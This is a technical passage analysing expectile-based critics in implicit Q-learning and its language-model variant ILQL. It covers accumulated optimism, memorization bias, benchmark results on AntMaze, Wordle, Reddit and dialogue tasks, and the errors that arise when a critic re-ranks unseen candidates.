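But the estimate is accurate only for a policy that keeps choosing well. At τ = 0.9, the implicit policy chooses correctly 90% of the time at every step. Suppose developers use the critic to choose the first step and leave the other nine to a generator that imitates the log. After a correct first step, the critic predicts a 0.39 probability of success, but the actual probability is 0.002. By yardstick (c), the score is about 200 times too high, although the critic still ranks the correct first step above the wrong one.

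### Errors that build up on the way back

The exact solution has correct Q-values, and a trained network doesn't. If all actions in a state are equally good and the critic's errors on them have a standard deviation of 1 point, the 0.9 expectile is 0.86 points too high, as in the previous section. This error goes into the target for the state before, where the expectile of a new set of errors adds another 0.86. With γ = 1, the overestimate reaches 8.6 points after ten steps, or 3.4 points at τ = 0.7. (These figures assume independent errors of the same size at every step.)

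Real differences between actions can raise the value estimate only as far as the in-support maximum, but the optimism passed back through the sequence can raise it further. With γ = 0.99, this optimism does not level off until it reaches 86 points.

One way to slow the build-up of optimism is to use estimates less often. The method in *Upper-Expectile Multi-Step Q-Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* adds up the rewards of four steps before it uses an estimate, so errors in the estimate enter a quarter as often. The disadvantage is that its expectile then covers everything that happens during those four steps, including chance events.

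*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) measured a related build-up of overestimation in a simulated running robot. It tested a different algorithm from implicit Q-learning, one that repeatedly improved a policy against Q-values trained on the same data. For 1,000 logged state-action pairs, it compared the Q-values with true values estimated by running the policy three times from each state, and the Q-values became too high as training went on. Q networks trained from scratch on separate data did not show the same overestimation, even though their squared error also tended to grow. The upward bias thus came from using the same errors both to choose actions and to evaluate them. Implicit Q-learning never chooses an action from outside the log, but it does fit V to Q-values that contain the Q network's errors on its own training examples.

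### When every history occurs only once

The squared error in the Q loss removes the effect of luck only if the network averages over several outcomes of the same action in the same state. Data from a maze with a few dozen positions contain such repeats, but logs of long conversations almost never do. Each reply then has a single target in the Q loss, and a large enough network can reduce its error to zero by memorizing that target, whether the outcome was typical or lucky.

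Suppose the agent offers a refund in each of a hundred similar support conversations, and each offer has a 10% chance of satisfying the customer, whatever its wording. A Q network that generalizes across the conversations gives every offer a value of 0.1, so V is 0.1 at any τ. A network that memorizes the outcomes gives the ten successful offers a value of 1 and the other ninety a value of 0. If V treats the hundred histories as nearly the same state, its 0.9 expectile over these values is 0.5. The critic has wrongly learned that the right wording makes success more likely. If the Q network memorized only half of each outcome's deviation from 0.1, V would be 0.3.

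This inflation occurs only if Q distinguishes the histories more finely than V does. If V memorized them too, there would be no upward bias on average. It is plausible that the networks differ in this way, because Q also takes the reply as input and so has more detail to memorize. Kostrikov and colleagues don't discuss histories that occur only once, and the refund example is calculated from their losses, not measured. The closest published argument is in *HIQL*, which discusses data without actions, where a good choice and a lucky event look the same.

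In a solo task with a reliable checker, memorization does less harm. If a logged proof passes the check, it will pass again if repeated from the same point, so a Q-value of 1 is correct for that exact history. However, V may wrongly assign that value to a history that only looks similar.

### Taking the lower of two Q networks

Kostrikov and colleagues use the lower of two Q networks' predictions when they fit V and when they weight actions for the policy. They took this technique from earlier work on online reinforcement learning. It is meant to stop an action from getting a high value just because one network overestimates it.

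If the actions are equally good and the two networks' errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the lower prediction is on average 0.56 points too low. The 0.9 expectile of the lower predictions is 0.13 points too high, compared with 0.86 for a single network. At τ = 0.7, it is 0.29 points too low. The downward bias from taking the lower prediction and the upward bias from the expectile cancel at τ ≈ 0.85. A critic that uses the lower prediction can therefore be pessimistic about equally good actions even when τ is above 0.5, and bootstrapping passes that pessimism back through the sequence as it does optimism.

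In practice the two networks' errors are not independent, because the standard algorithm trains both on the whole log with the same targets, and they usually differ only in their random starting weights. If both memorize that a refund offer succeeded, both predict 1, so the minimum is also 1. Taking the minimum can remove errors that the networks make separately, but not the effect of lucky outcomes recorded in the data. A Q network trained on different conversations could not have memorized that outcome, and the control experiment in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* suggests that splitting the data would remove some of the bias.

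### The maze and the benchmark results

Kostrikov and colleagues first tested whether implicit Q-learning passes values back correctly in a small U-shaped maze with a reward of 10 at the goal. One move in four sent the agent to a random position. The logged data contained 1 optimal trajectory and 99 of random moves. They compared implicit Q-learning at τ = 0.95 with one-step learning, which estimates the average value of the logged behaviour and then improves the policy once.

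The one-step values shrank so quickly with distance from the goal that the differences between actions were lost in noise, and the resulting policy was poor. The implicit Q-learning values closely matched the true optimum. Because transitions in the maze were partly random, the result also supports using separate networks for V and Q. But the maze is small enough for a hundred trajectories to pass through the same positions many times, so the Q network could average over the random transitions.

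"Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning" also reports results on D4RL, a collection of logged datasets for simulated robots. In its AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot has to get through a maze. The logs for the larger mazes contain few or no good complete routes, so an agent has to combine the beginning of one trajectory with the end of another. Over six AntMaze datasets, each with a maximum score of 100, implicit Q-learning scored 378.0 in total. Conservative Q-learning, which penalizes high value estimates, scored 303.6, and one-step learning scored 125.3.

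Most of implicit Q-learning's advantage came from the harder mazes. On the two largest, it scored 39.6 and 47.5, compared with 15.8 and 14.9 for conservative Q-learning and 0 on both for one-step learning. Conservative Q-learning scored higher on one of the two smallest mazes, 84.0 to 62.2.

On nine locomotion datasets, where many logs already contain nearly optimal behaviour, the totals were almost equal: 692.4 for implicit Q-learning, 698.5 for conservative Q-learning and 684.6 for one-step learning. We would expect this from the ten-step example, since passing an expectile back through the sequence helps most when good actions are rare at many successive steps, and adds little when the average logged behaviour is already good. All of these scores measure how well the trained policies did, not how accurate the values of V were.

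The benchmark results are now mainly of historical interest. In August 2026, *Upper-Expectile Multi-Step Q-Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* listed an average success rate of 6.6% for implicit Q-learning on twenty OGBench tasks, compared with 69.0% for the best version of its own method. The 6.6% came from earlier papers, and the two methods differ in how they turn Q-values into a policy, so the gap doesn't measure only the quality of the critics.

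## Steering tokens and re-ranking replies with implicit language Q-learning

In implicit language Q-learning, Snell and colleagues change implicit Q-learning in two ways so that it can guide a language model. The critic is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it reads the whole conversation so far because the last line alone rarely determines what will happen next. The critic's values then shift the token probabilities of a model that imitates the logged conversations.

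### Three copies of one language model

Training fine-tunes separate copies of GPT-2 small, a pretrained language model. One copy, which stands in for the behaviour policy, learns to imitate the agent's side of the logged conversations without using the rewards.

Another copy becomes the critic, which feeds three small output networks, called heads, at every position in the text. Each of the two Q heads outputs a Q-value for every token in the vocabulary, and the V head outputs one number for the text so far. The heads train on the V and Q losses of implicit Q-learning, with single tokens as the actions and a discount factor of 0.99. The last copy is the target network, whose weights slowly follow the critic's. It supplies the Q-values that V is fitted to, each of which is the lower of the two Q heads' predictions, as in the original algorithm.

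In these tasks, only the token that ends a turn can earn a reward, so a token in the middle of a question gets its value entirely from later positions. The discount accumulates token by token, so a loss of 1 point a hundred decisions later counts as only 0.37 points. When all rewards are negative, as in the guessing game, discounting raises the estimates at any τ, so a critic can look optimistic for a reason unrelated to the expectile.

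The original implicit Q-learning uses its values to reweight examples, then trains a separate policy on them. Snell and colleagues tried this on the guessing game with the "y/n" reward, which penalizes questions answered "yes" or "no". One setting of β scored −5.96, but the other two scored −11.75 and −12.11, worse than plain imitation at −10.85. They suspect that the weights make the gradients too noisy.

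Implicit language Q-learning leaves the imitation model unchanged and adds β(Q − V) to its token log-probabilities during generation, so developers can change β without retraining. At β = ∞, the imitation model has no effect, and the method always chooses the token with the critic's highest Q.

### Why the critic needs a conservative penalty

A Q head has about 50,000 outputs, and the squared error on each logged token directly trains only one of them. The other outputs take whatever values the network produces. Those values do no harm during training, because V is an expectile over logged tokens only. But steering applies the shift to the whole vocabulary, and the imitation model gives a little probability even to tokens that never follow similar text in the log.

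Suppose the model gives one of these tokens a probability of 0.0001, and the critic overrates that token by 1.5 points while every other token has an advantage of zero. With β = 8, the shift multiplies the token's weight by e¹², or about 160,000. After rescaling, the model writes the token 94% of the time.

One remedy is to remove unlikely tokens before applying the shift, or to sharpen the imitation model's probabilities. Snell and colleagues found that this often worked, but they preferred to correct the Q-values during training, which left less to tune afterwards. For each logged token a, they add this term to the loss:

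−α · log( exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,a′) )

The sum runs over every token a′ in the vocabulary, and α sets the weight of the penalty. The conservative penalty is the cross-entropy loss that language models normally train on, with Q-values in place of the model's token scores. A language model outputs a score for every token and turns the scores into probabilities with the same fraction. Its loss is minus the log-probability of the token that came next.

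The fraction gives each token a′ a probability p(a′). A training step pushes the Q-value of the logged token a up with strength α(1 − p(a)) and pushes every other token's down with strength α·p(a′). An overrated token has a high p, so the push against it is strong. If all the Q-values at a position rise by the same amount, p and the penalty stay the same, so the penalty can't correct an error in the overall level of the scores.

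With no other loss, p would come to match the behaviour policy, and the Q-values would equal its log-probabilities plus a constant. The critic would simply be another imitation model. In the full loss the penalty competes with the squared error, and setting the derivative to zero shows where the two balance for a logged token:

Q(a) = target(a) + (α/2) · (1 − p(a)/μ(a))

μ(a) is the token's frequency at that point in the log. A rare but valuable token has p far above μ, so its Q-value falls below its target. The penalty therefore lowers the Q-values of some tokens in the data as well as those of tokens absent from it.

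To see the effect on optimism, treat each question in the guessing game as a single token, with 20% dog questions worth −4 and 80% weather questions worth −9. At α = 1, the Q-values settle at −5.84 and −8.54. Their average over the log is still −8, but the gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 2.7, and the 0.9 expectile falls from −5.54 to −6.67. The penalty has undone nearly half of the expectile's lift above the average. (These figures follow from the losses and don't come from a trained critic.)

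Snell and colleagues set α by hand to 1 for the guessing game, 0.25 for Reddit comments and 0.0001 for the word game Wordle. They report that α mattered little when the imitation model helped generate the text, but needed careful tuning when the critic generated it alone. Their results with the critic alone (β = ∞) fit this. In the guessing game, it achieved the best token-level score on the "y/n" reward, −5.57, compared with −5.69 when it steered the imitation model at β = 16. On Wordle it scored −6.00, which means six wrong guesses in every game. The likely reason for the difference is that the Q-values contain enough imitation to keep the text sensible at α = 1 but not at 0.0001, although the two tasks differ in other ways too.

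### Scoring whole replies

Snell and colleagues also built a version that treats a whole reply as one action. Its Q heads output a single number at the end of the reply, and the critic bootstraps from turn to turn instead of token to token. At each turn, the critic re-ranks 4, 8 or 16 replies sampled from the imitation model.

This version omits the conservative penalty, which would require a sum over every possible reply. Sampling gives some protection instead, because the imitation model might plausibly write any of the candidates, but most of them are still new to the critic.

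*CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier system, also re-ranks whole replies but does not use an expectile. It computes the target for a reply from the highest Q-value among sampled replies to the next message, with five samples prepared for each logged turn. Taking the maximum is another source of optimism. If one reply in ten succeeds and the critic judges them all correctly, the best of five has an average value of 0.41, which lies between the expectiles at τ = 0.7 and τ = 0.9.

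But CHAI has to score replies that aren't in the logged data during training. Verma and colleagues warn that a Q-function trained on logged responses is "unlikely to make accurate predictions for arbitrary strings", and one version of CHAI applies the conservative penalty to whole replies.

Verma and colleagues tested CHAI as a seller haggling over Craigslist advertisements with five simulated buyers. With the penalty, CHAI closed 88.7% of its deals and earned 0.67 of the list price on average, counting failed deals as zero. Without it, CHAI closed 81.9% and earned 0.65. The language model alone closed 32.9% and earned 0.21. Scoring the candidates therefore mattered far more than the penalty. CHAI sampled candidates in proportion to exp(Q), because the researchers found that always using the highest-scoring one made the replies too repetitive.

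### Results on the guessing game

Snell and colleagues compared these methods on 1,024 new games with a simulated answerer. A game ends once the correct picture has overtaken half of the pictures that ranked ahead of it at the start. These are the average "y/n" scores of the critics that re-rank whole replies, each with a margin of error of 0.13 to 0.18:

| Critic | 4 replies | 8 replies | 16 replies |
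|---|---|---|---|
| Average (τ = 0.5) | −7.82 | −7.39 | −7.35 |
| Upper expectile (τ = 0.7) | −7.08 | −6.04 | −5.89 |
| CHAI, α = 1 | −7.03 | −5.87 | −5.57 |
| CHAI, α = 10 | −8.43 | −8.24 | −8.28 |

The upper expectile did better at every sample size, and its lead grew from 0.74 points with four replies to 1.46 with sixteen. Extra candidates help only if the critic can pick out the good ones, so this is fairly good evidence that the upper expectile improved the ranking.

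The published score for the upper expectile, −5.89, is the best of nine settings, while the score for the average, −7.35, is the best of three. Picking the best settings can't explain the gap, because every upper expectile tested scored between −5.89 and −5.93 with sixteen replies.

The scores don't measure how inflated the Q-values were, because re-ranking depends only on the differences between Q-values. Snell and colleagues did not compare the critic's predictions with the totals the games later reached. All their models were GPT-2 small, which writes much weaker candidates than a current language model, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current models.

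The upper expectile made less difference for the token-level critic, scoring −5.57 compared with −5.91 for the average, with error margins of about 0.13 on both. The conservative penalty may be part of the reason, since it counteracts the expectile's upward bias and only the token-level critic has it. That difference between the critics also makes it hard to tell whether tokens are a better unit than replies. The token-level version was faster, taking about 5 seconds per dialogue compared with 22 for re-ranking.

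Token-level conservative Q-learning, which uses the highest Q-value in the entire vocabulary as its target, is a more telling comparison. Even with the penalty, its best score was −7.32, worse than the critic that used a plain average. At α = 0.1 it did no better than −10.08, close to plain imitation. We would expect this if the maximum keeps selecting overrated tokens and bootstrapping passes their errors back.

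CHAI matched the best token-level score without an expectile. Snell and colleagues describe it as less stable because its scores varied more across settings, with a standard deviation of 1.11 compared with 0.46 for the token-level method and 0.51 for the whole-reply version. But they varied CHAI's penalty weight by a factor of 100 while keeping their own token-level critic at a hand-chosen weight. Most of CHAI's spread comes from α = 10, where extra candidates barely helped, probably because the penalty made the critic score replies by how typical they were. Without that setting, the standard deviation falls to about 0.64.

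The reward also had to differ from what the people in the log were already doing for the token-level critic to clearly outperform plain imitation. Under the ordinary reward, which has no penalty for "yes" and "no", the critic scored −5.21 and imitation scored −5.25. Under a stricter reward that penalizes "yes", "no" and vague answers, the critic scored −6.57 and imitation scored −15.16.

The questions that earned these scores were not always good. In one published dialogue under the stricter reward, the questioner asks about the color of people's shirts, then their pants, then their shirts and pants again. The answers are short and contain none of the penalized words, but the repeated questions add no information.

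### A misleading opening in Wordle

The clearest demonstration of optimism passing back through a sequence comes from a log of Wordle games that Snell and colleagues built for the purpose. A Wordle player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word. Colored feedback shows which letters are right, and the player loses 1 point for each wrong guess.

An expert policy played 9% of the games in the log, and a moderate policy that often guesses at random played 45.5%. A deliberately bad policy, which makes the expert's first two guesses and then keeps repeating them, played the remaining 45.5%.

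The expert's opening therefore looks bad on average, since only one in six of the games that begin with it continue well. Suppose that expert games end at −4, sabotaged games at −6 and moderate games at −5. An average critic values the expert's opening at −5.7 and prefers the moderate one. A 0.9 expectile over the third guess values it at −4.7, which reverses the preference. (The moderate opening would gain something too, because the moderate player's later guesses vary in quality.)

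The trained critics behaved this way too. The critic trained at τ = 0.5 preferred the moderate opening, while the upper-expectile critic more often gave the higher Q-value to the expert's opening. This confirms the mechanism in a trained transformer, but the data were designed to reveal it, and Snell and colleagues acknowledge that real language tasks may not have this structure.

They also trained on 214,930 human games from Twitter, filling in matching words from a list of 200 because the posts showed only the colors. The upper expectile scored −2.13 and the average −2.23, each with a margin of 0.03, so the upper expectile still helped on human play, but only by a tenth of a guess. Plain imitation scored −2.61, and the expert policy −1.75.

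### Reddit comments and the loss of variety

The upper expectile has its largest effect on Reddit comments, but this result is also the hardest to interpret. Snell and colleagues trained critics on 4 million comments, with a reward of 10 if a comment's votes were positive and 0 otherwise. New comments have no votes, so the researchers scored them with a separate language model, trained on held-out comments to predict whether the votes would be positive. The critic with τ = 0.6 scored 9.83, compared with 6.23 for the average critic and 7.06 for fine-tuning on positively rated comments alone.

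The two critics reached their best scores at very different steering strengths. At β = 1 their scores were nearly the same, 6.29 and 6.23. As β rose to 32, the upper-expectile critic's score rose to 9.83, while the average critic's fell to 0.09. So the gap came from what each critic scored highly when the imitation model had little influence left.

By then the winning model's comments had almost no variety. Their entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its choices, was 0.18 nats, compared with 128 for plain imitation. At 0.18 nats, the model almost always writes the same comment in a given situation, so its score depends heavily on whether the judge happens to rate a few stock replies highly.

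When the critics learned from the judge's own ratings instead of real votes, both scored a perfect 10. Human raters could not reliably predict votes without knowing the conversation and the community, so they could not resolve the question.

A second Reddit task rewards comments that pass a toxicity filter, with 0 for a clean comment, −5 for a moderately toxic one and −10 for a toxic one. It shows how variety falls as β rises. These are the results for the upper-expectile critic:

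| β | Average reward | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.15 | 290 |
| 2 | −1.16 | 222 |
| 4 | −0.47 | 151 |
| 8 | −0.12 | 79 |
| 16 | −0.01 | 15 |
| 32 | 0.00 | 2 |

Most of the improvement comes by β = 8, and raising β further adds little while removing nearly all the remaining variety. People shown sets of five comments judged the set written at β = 4 more diverse than the set written at β = 32 in 282 of 289 comparisons. They also confirmed the drop in toxicity, rating as toxic 43 of 159 comments from plain imitation, 4 of 164 at β = 4, and none of 164 at β = 32.

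The average critic also reached a perfect toxicity score, so the upper expectile made no visible difference to the reward here. At β = 32, however, its comments had an entropy of 0.03 nats and scored exactly zero on every measure of similarity to real comments. This suggests that it had learned to avoid toxicity by producing empty comments.

### Tests on other dialogue tasks

Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, tried the method as a re-ranker for customer-service replies. DistilGPT2, a small model, generated the candidates. A reply counted as a success if it was close enough in meaning to the human agent's actual reply. They trained the critic at τ = 0.7 on six replies per conversation, one from the human and five from the model, so that it could compare several replies to the same message.

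On a retail dataset, replies chosen by the critic succeeded 28.5% of the time, compared with 25.1% when the language model ranked the candidates by its own probabilities. On movie-ticket conversations the figures were 43.9% and 38.8%, though a model conditioned on high rewards did about as well, at 44.2%. The gains are modest, and without a version at τ = 0.5 we can't tell how much the upper expectile contributed. Each task also ended after one reply, so optimism could not pass back from later turns.

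Sodhi and colleagues changed the conservative penalty to pull the critic towards the language model's token probabilities instead of the logged tokens. Results improved as the penalty's weight increased to about 0.05, then got worse as the penalty began to dominate the other losses.

Results were less favorable on a benchmark of longer tasks. *LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, including Snell, 2023) compared implicit language Q-learning with a critic that predicts the total reward that followed each token in the log, without bootstrapping or an expectile. On a scale where 50 is the average of the log and 100 is the maximum, implicit language Q-learning won clearly on text mazes where the agent could see its position, 99.9 to 75.0, and narrowly on Wordle, 97.7 to 94.9.

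Implicit language Q-learning scored lower on all three dialogue tasks than a method that uses neither bootstrapping nor an expectile. It scored 82.9 against 87.1 in a game of twenty questions, 75.0 against 88.0 in guessing a speaker's home city, and 46.3 against 57.2 in selling cars, where it did slightly worse than the average of its own training data. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that bootstrapping may be harder to scale to complex text. Because the two methods differ in both bootstrapping and the expectile, we can't tell which one caused the lower scores. Both would work less well on long conversations, which almost never repeat, than on positions in a maze, which do.

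## What happens when the critic ranks candidates it never saw

Implicit Q-learning evaluates Q only on logged actions during training, but during re-ranking the critic scores new samples from a generator, almost none of which appear word for word in the log. *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges this mismatch in a robot control model, whose critic learns from old data and then scores samples from a policy that later training has changed. The report uses an objective in the style of implicit Q-learning, chosen to bias the critic towards "conservative, in-distribution values".

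That objective keeps unseen actions out of the training targets, but it doesn't limit the scores the critic later gives them. The resulting errors are harmful mainly when they differ between candidates.

### Inflation that leaves the order alone

Suppose a generator drafts three replies that would succeed 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. A critic that scores them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 overestimates each by 0.4 but still picks the best one. Another critic scores them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5. It overestimates only the second reply, by 0.3, so its average error is 0.1, but it picks that reply instead of the best one. A critic's average overestimate is therefore a poor measure of how well it ranks replies.

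A critic can inflate candidates' scores by different amounts and still rank them correctly. For example, if each reply leaves exactly one more choice to make, a critic with τ = 0.9 multiplies the odds of success by nine, which turns probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 into 0.69, 0.79 and 0.90. The order stays the same, but the gaps between the scores change. This affects steering because the shift β(Q − V) depends on those gaps.

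Shared inflation also matters when someone compares a score with a fixed threshold. If an agent may act without asking a person only when its score exceeds 0.8, a critic that scores everything 0.4 too high will let it act far too often.

### When only the final answer earns a reward

Suppose a generator writes sixteen complete solutions to a maths problem, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. Nothing follows a complete solution, so the target for Q is just the reward, with no V term for a next state. Kostrikov and colleagues train Q with an ordinary squared error, so the best Q-value for a solution is its probability of passing the check. Raising τ from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise V for the problem as a whole but leave the best Q-value for each solution unchanged.

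Optimism enters a score only through the V of later states, so it can affect the scores of half-finished proofs, early replies in a conversation and an agent's next click. With a token-level critic, it can affect the score of any token before the last one.

There are two exceptions. The first is the critic of Snell and colleagues, whose Q and V heads share a transformer, so the V loss also shapes the features that Q depends on. Changing τ could therefore indirectly alter the scores of finished answers, though nobody can predict the direction from the losses alone. The second is any critic that applies the expectile loss directly to Q. If half of all graders would give an essay 1 and the rest would give it 0, such a critic scores the essay 0.9 at τ = 0.9 and ranks it above one that every grader gives 0.8.

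### How optimism can reverse two candidates

Even a critic with no errors can rank two unfinished candidates in the wrong order for a particular generator. Suppose the log comes from that generator, γ = 1, and A and B are two first steps of a solution. After A, the generator needs to make one more good choice, which it does 40% of the time. After B, it needs to make two good choices, each of which it makes 60% of the time, so it succeeds 36% of the time.

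At τ = 0.9, the odds formula gives a critic value of 0.857 for A. Each of B's two choices contributes a factor of 0.931, so B's value is 0.931² = 0.867, and the critic ranks B higher.

| Candidate | One sample per choice | Critic, τ = 0.7 | Critic, τ = 0.9 | Best of four at each choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.609 | 0.857 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.605 | 0.867 | 0.95 |

The critic is wrong to rank B above A if the generator samples once at each later choice, but right if a perfect selector picks from four samples at each one. With two samples, B is already better, 0.71 to 0.64. The critic's ranking switches at τ ≈ 0.73, so a critic trained at τ = 0.7 would narrowly favor A.

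Both scores are exact for the implicit policy, which makes good choices more often than the generator does. The disagreement arises because optimism reduces several small risks more than it does one large risk. If the overall success rate is 36%, the critic's value at τ = 0.9 is 0.835 when success depends on one choice, 0.867 when it depends on two and 0.888 when it depends on ten. An expectile critic therefore favors candidates that leave many fairly easy choices over those that leave one hard choice. A generator that samples once per choice would succeed 36% of the time in all three cases.

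The critic also treats choice and luck differently. Suppose a third candidate, C, succeeds whenever a website is working, which is 60% of the time. Q averages over luck, so C scores 0.6, below A's 0.857. C is still the better choice for a generator that samples once, because it would succeed with A only 40% of the time.

The right τ therefore depends partly on what happens after the choice. Re-ranking at every later step makes the generator behave more like the implicit policy, so reversals are a greater concern for developers who re-rank once and then let the generator finish alone. In this example, though, the critic's scores for A and B differ by only 0.01. Most trained networks make larger errors than that, and those errors can reverse the order at any τ.

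### Scores for text unlike the log

Extrapolation errors are the errors a critic makes on candidates unlike anything in its training data. In the guessing game, a critic may learn from the log that questions about the dog lead to a final score of −4. Suppose the generator offers two new questions, "What is the dog wearing?" and "What dog is the dog?" The first might really lead to −4.5 and the second to −9. The critic could easily score both near −4, since its training never required it to distinguish a sensible question about the dog from a meaningless one.

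No term in the plain losses corrects this error, because none of them is computed on either question. Implicit Q-learning keeps such errors out of its training targets but doesn't remove them from the critic, so they are still there when somebody uses it on new text.

If the generator imitates the logged replies, its typical samples will resemble them, and the critic's errors on those samples should be about as large as on held-out data. The risk of larger errors comes from the generator's occasional odd samples, or from a generator that writes quite differently from the people or models that produced the log.

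A critic can extrapolate even when no action is new. The critic of Pei and colleagues chooses among 25 treatments, and the patient records contain treatments from across that range. But doctors almost never give some of those treatments to some kinds of patient, so the critic has to extrapolate the outcomes for those patients. Pei and colleagues warn that maximizing the estimated value is "drawn toward precisely the treatments the records cannot verify".

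### Picking the largest error

Selection creates a further error even if the critic is right on average. Suppose N candidates are equally good, and the critic's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. The highest score will then be too high by an average of about 1.0 standard deviation for N = 4, 1.4 for N = 8 and 1.8 for N = 16. Any error that all the candidates share does not add to this selection error.

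This error makes the winning score misleading, but it doesn't by itself make re-ranking harmful. Suppose the candidates' true values and the critic's errors each have a standard deviation of 1 point. The best-scoring of sixteen candidates will then appear to be 2.5 points above average, and half of that gap will be real. The true gain grows with the number of candidates, from 0.7 points with four to 1.0 with eight and 1.2 with sixteen.

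For more candidates to make things worse, some of them have to be badly overrated. Suppose 5% of a generator's samples are nonsense that the critic scores above everything else. The other 95% succeed 30% of the time, and the critic ranks those perfectly. The chosen reply succeeds only if none of the N samples is nonsense and at least one of them is good:

| Candidates | 1 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
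| Success rate | 29% | 62% | 65% | 44% | 4% |

The critic is excellent on 95% of the samples, yet re-ranking 64 of them gives much worse results than not re-ranking at all. These figures follow from the assumptions, not from a trained critic. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the same problem in language models whose answers are ranked by a reward model, which scores complete responses. When the reward model chooses among many responses, the chosen one can differ a lot from the generator's typical responses, and its true quality can be poor.

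Re-ranking N samples has a safeguard that steering lacks, because it can select a candidate at most N times as often as the generator would write it. If a nonsense reply has a probability of 0.0001, best-of-16 selects it at most 0.16% of the time. A steering shift of 12 in log-probability could raise a token with that probability to 94%. But the risk from re-ranking adds up over a long conversation. If one sample in a thousand is nonsense that the critic always ranks first, the chance of at least one nonsense reply in fifty turns is about 5% with one sample per turn and 55% with best-of-16.

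Developers can also lower the scores of unfamiliar candidates. *From Curiosity to Caution* subtracts a penalty that is meant to be small for typical responses and large for atypical ones. This works only if the penalty is larger for unusual bad answers than for unusual good ones, or if good answers are common enough that losing the unusual ones matters little. Pei and colleagues instead favor treatments for which their two Q-networks give similar estimates, though networks trained on the same records can have the same errors.

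They also compared this approach with choosing the critic's favorite from all 25 treatments. To evaluate each policy, they reweighted old records by how much more often the policy would give each treatment than doctors did, and capped weights that got too large. Fewer weights needed capping when the critic chose only among the language model's proposals. This suggests that the proposals kept the choices closer to treatments that the records can help evaluate, although it doesn't prove that the critic scored them correctly.

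### How a higher τ can feed both errors

A higher τ can make extrapolation worse by putting larger errors into the targets that the critic generalizes from. When only one action in ten succeeds, the sampling error in V is about 2.8 times as large at τ = 0.9 as for the plain average. If V is too high for the state that follows a logged reply, the target for that reply is also too high. The network may then give similar scores to new replies that resemble it.

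The refund example from implicit Q-learning shows how large this effect could be. In that example, a Q network that memorized ten lucky outcomes out of a hundred led V to value a state at 0.5 instead of 0.1. A logged reply that led to the refund offer would inherit the 0.5, and so might every new reply with similar wording, but replies that led elsewhere would not. The error would therefore differ between candidates, which is harmful because it could change their ranking.

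The critic is more likely to choose the wrong candidate when the differences between true scores are small compared with its errors, and a high τ can shrink those differences. Suppose two partial solutions succeed 50% and 90% of the time, and the critic's typical error is 0.05 at any τ. At τ = 0.5, their true scores differ by 0.40, eight times the typical error. At τ = 0.9, the true scores are 0.90 and 0.99, and the gap is less than twice the error. At τ = 0.99, the gap is under 0.01, so the critic's errors mostly determine which solution scores higher.

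On hard problems, a high τ widens the gap between candidates' values. At τ = 0.9, success rates of 1% and 10% become values of 0.08 and 0.50, so the gap grows from 0.09 to 0.42. A high τ should therefore help a critic tell candidates apart when most continuations fail, but hinder it when most succeed. The benefit is smaller if the critic's errors come mainly from a small log, because a high τ magnifies those errors too.

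### Experiments with robots

The clearest evidence on new candidates comes from robotics, where Hansen-Estruch and colleagues varied the generator without changing how they trained the critic. Their agents sample N actions from a diffusion model, which generates samples by gradually removing noise and is trained to imitate the log, and take the one with the highest Q. In a toy test with two-dimensional data, a simple version of the diffusion model produced many outliers, while a larger, better-designed version produced far fewer. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues worried that the critic might give the outliers "erroneously high Q values".

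They then varied N on simulated robot tasks. With the simple sampler, more candidates led to lower scores, especially in the AntMaze tasks. With the better sampler, more candidates improved the scores on locomotion tasks and made little difference in the mazes. The sampler plays no part in training the critic, so the decline must have come from the simple sampler's candidates. The most likely explanation is that the critic overrated outliers, though they didn't measure the outliers' Q-values directly.

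With the better sampler, ranking new actions raised the total score over six AntMaze datasets from 378.0 for the original implicit Q-learning policy to 474.6, and the locomotion total from 692.4 to 739.2. An expectile critic can evidently rank actions it has never seen, provided that they are close to logged actions. For a language model, the equivalent precaution would be to avoid sampling settings that produce a lot of odd text.

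Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, asked whether poor results in offline reinforcement learning usually come from the critic at all. They trained critics and policies on different amounts of data across eight simulated environments, for a total of 15,488 runs. One of their ways of choosing actions was best-of-N from a model that imitates the log. They paired it with expectile critics and, on most tasks, with SARSA critics, which learn the average value of the logged behaviour. These are the average scores with best-of-N on five of the tasks:

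| Task | Average critic | Expectile critic |
|---|---|---|
| Large ant maze | 0 | 24 |
| Kitchen manipulation | 73 | 75 |
| Walker, exploratory data | 125 | 140 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | 89 | 77 |
| Walker, D4RL data | 81 | 68 |

The expectile critic was necessary in the maze, as in the original AntMaze experiments. On two of the three running tasks, it ranked actions worse than the critic that estimated the average did. This may be because optimism adds error where an average already ranks the actions well, but Park and colleagues did not test this explanation.

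How the agent chose actions often mattered more than which critic it used. For the walker with exploratory data, agents with expectile critics scored 99, 140 or 191, depending on how they turned Q-values into actions. A poor result from a re-ranked generator therefore does not by itself show that the critic is poor.

Park and colleagues also found that agents often fail because they reach unfamiliar states. On six tasks, they let agents trained on a log continue learning from their own experience, and compared their actions with those of an expert. In many cases the agents improved only in the states they visited themselves, while their errors barely changed in logged states and in held-out states from the same data. This comparison measures the policy's accuracy rather than the critic's, but a critic also has to score candidates in unfamiliar states, because one unusual reply from the generator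 makes the rest of the conversation unlike the log.

They advise collecting data that cover many situations, even if that means including worse actions. The same advice probably applies to critics that re-rank text, because a critic trained only on good replies has little chance to learn to recognize bad ones.

One of their results is more encouraging. They improved many agents without further training by moving each action slightly in the direction that raised its Q-value. The critic's scores must therefore have been informative for actions just outside the log, at least on those tasks. This may not carry over to text, where adding the word "not" is a tiny change that can reverse a reply's meaning.

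### Beam search and a model's own scores

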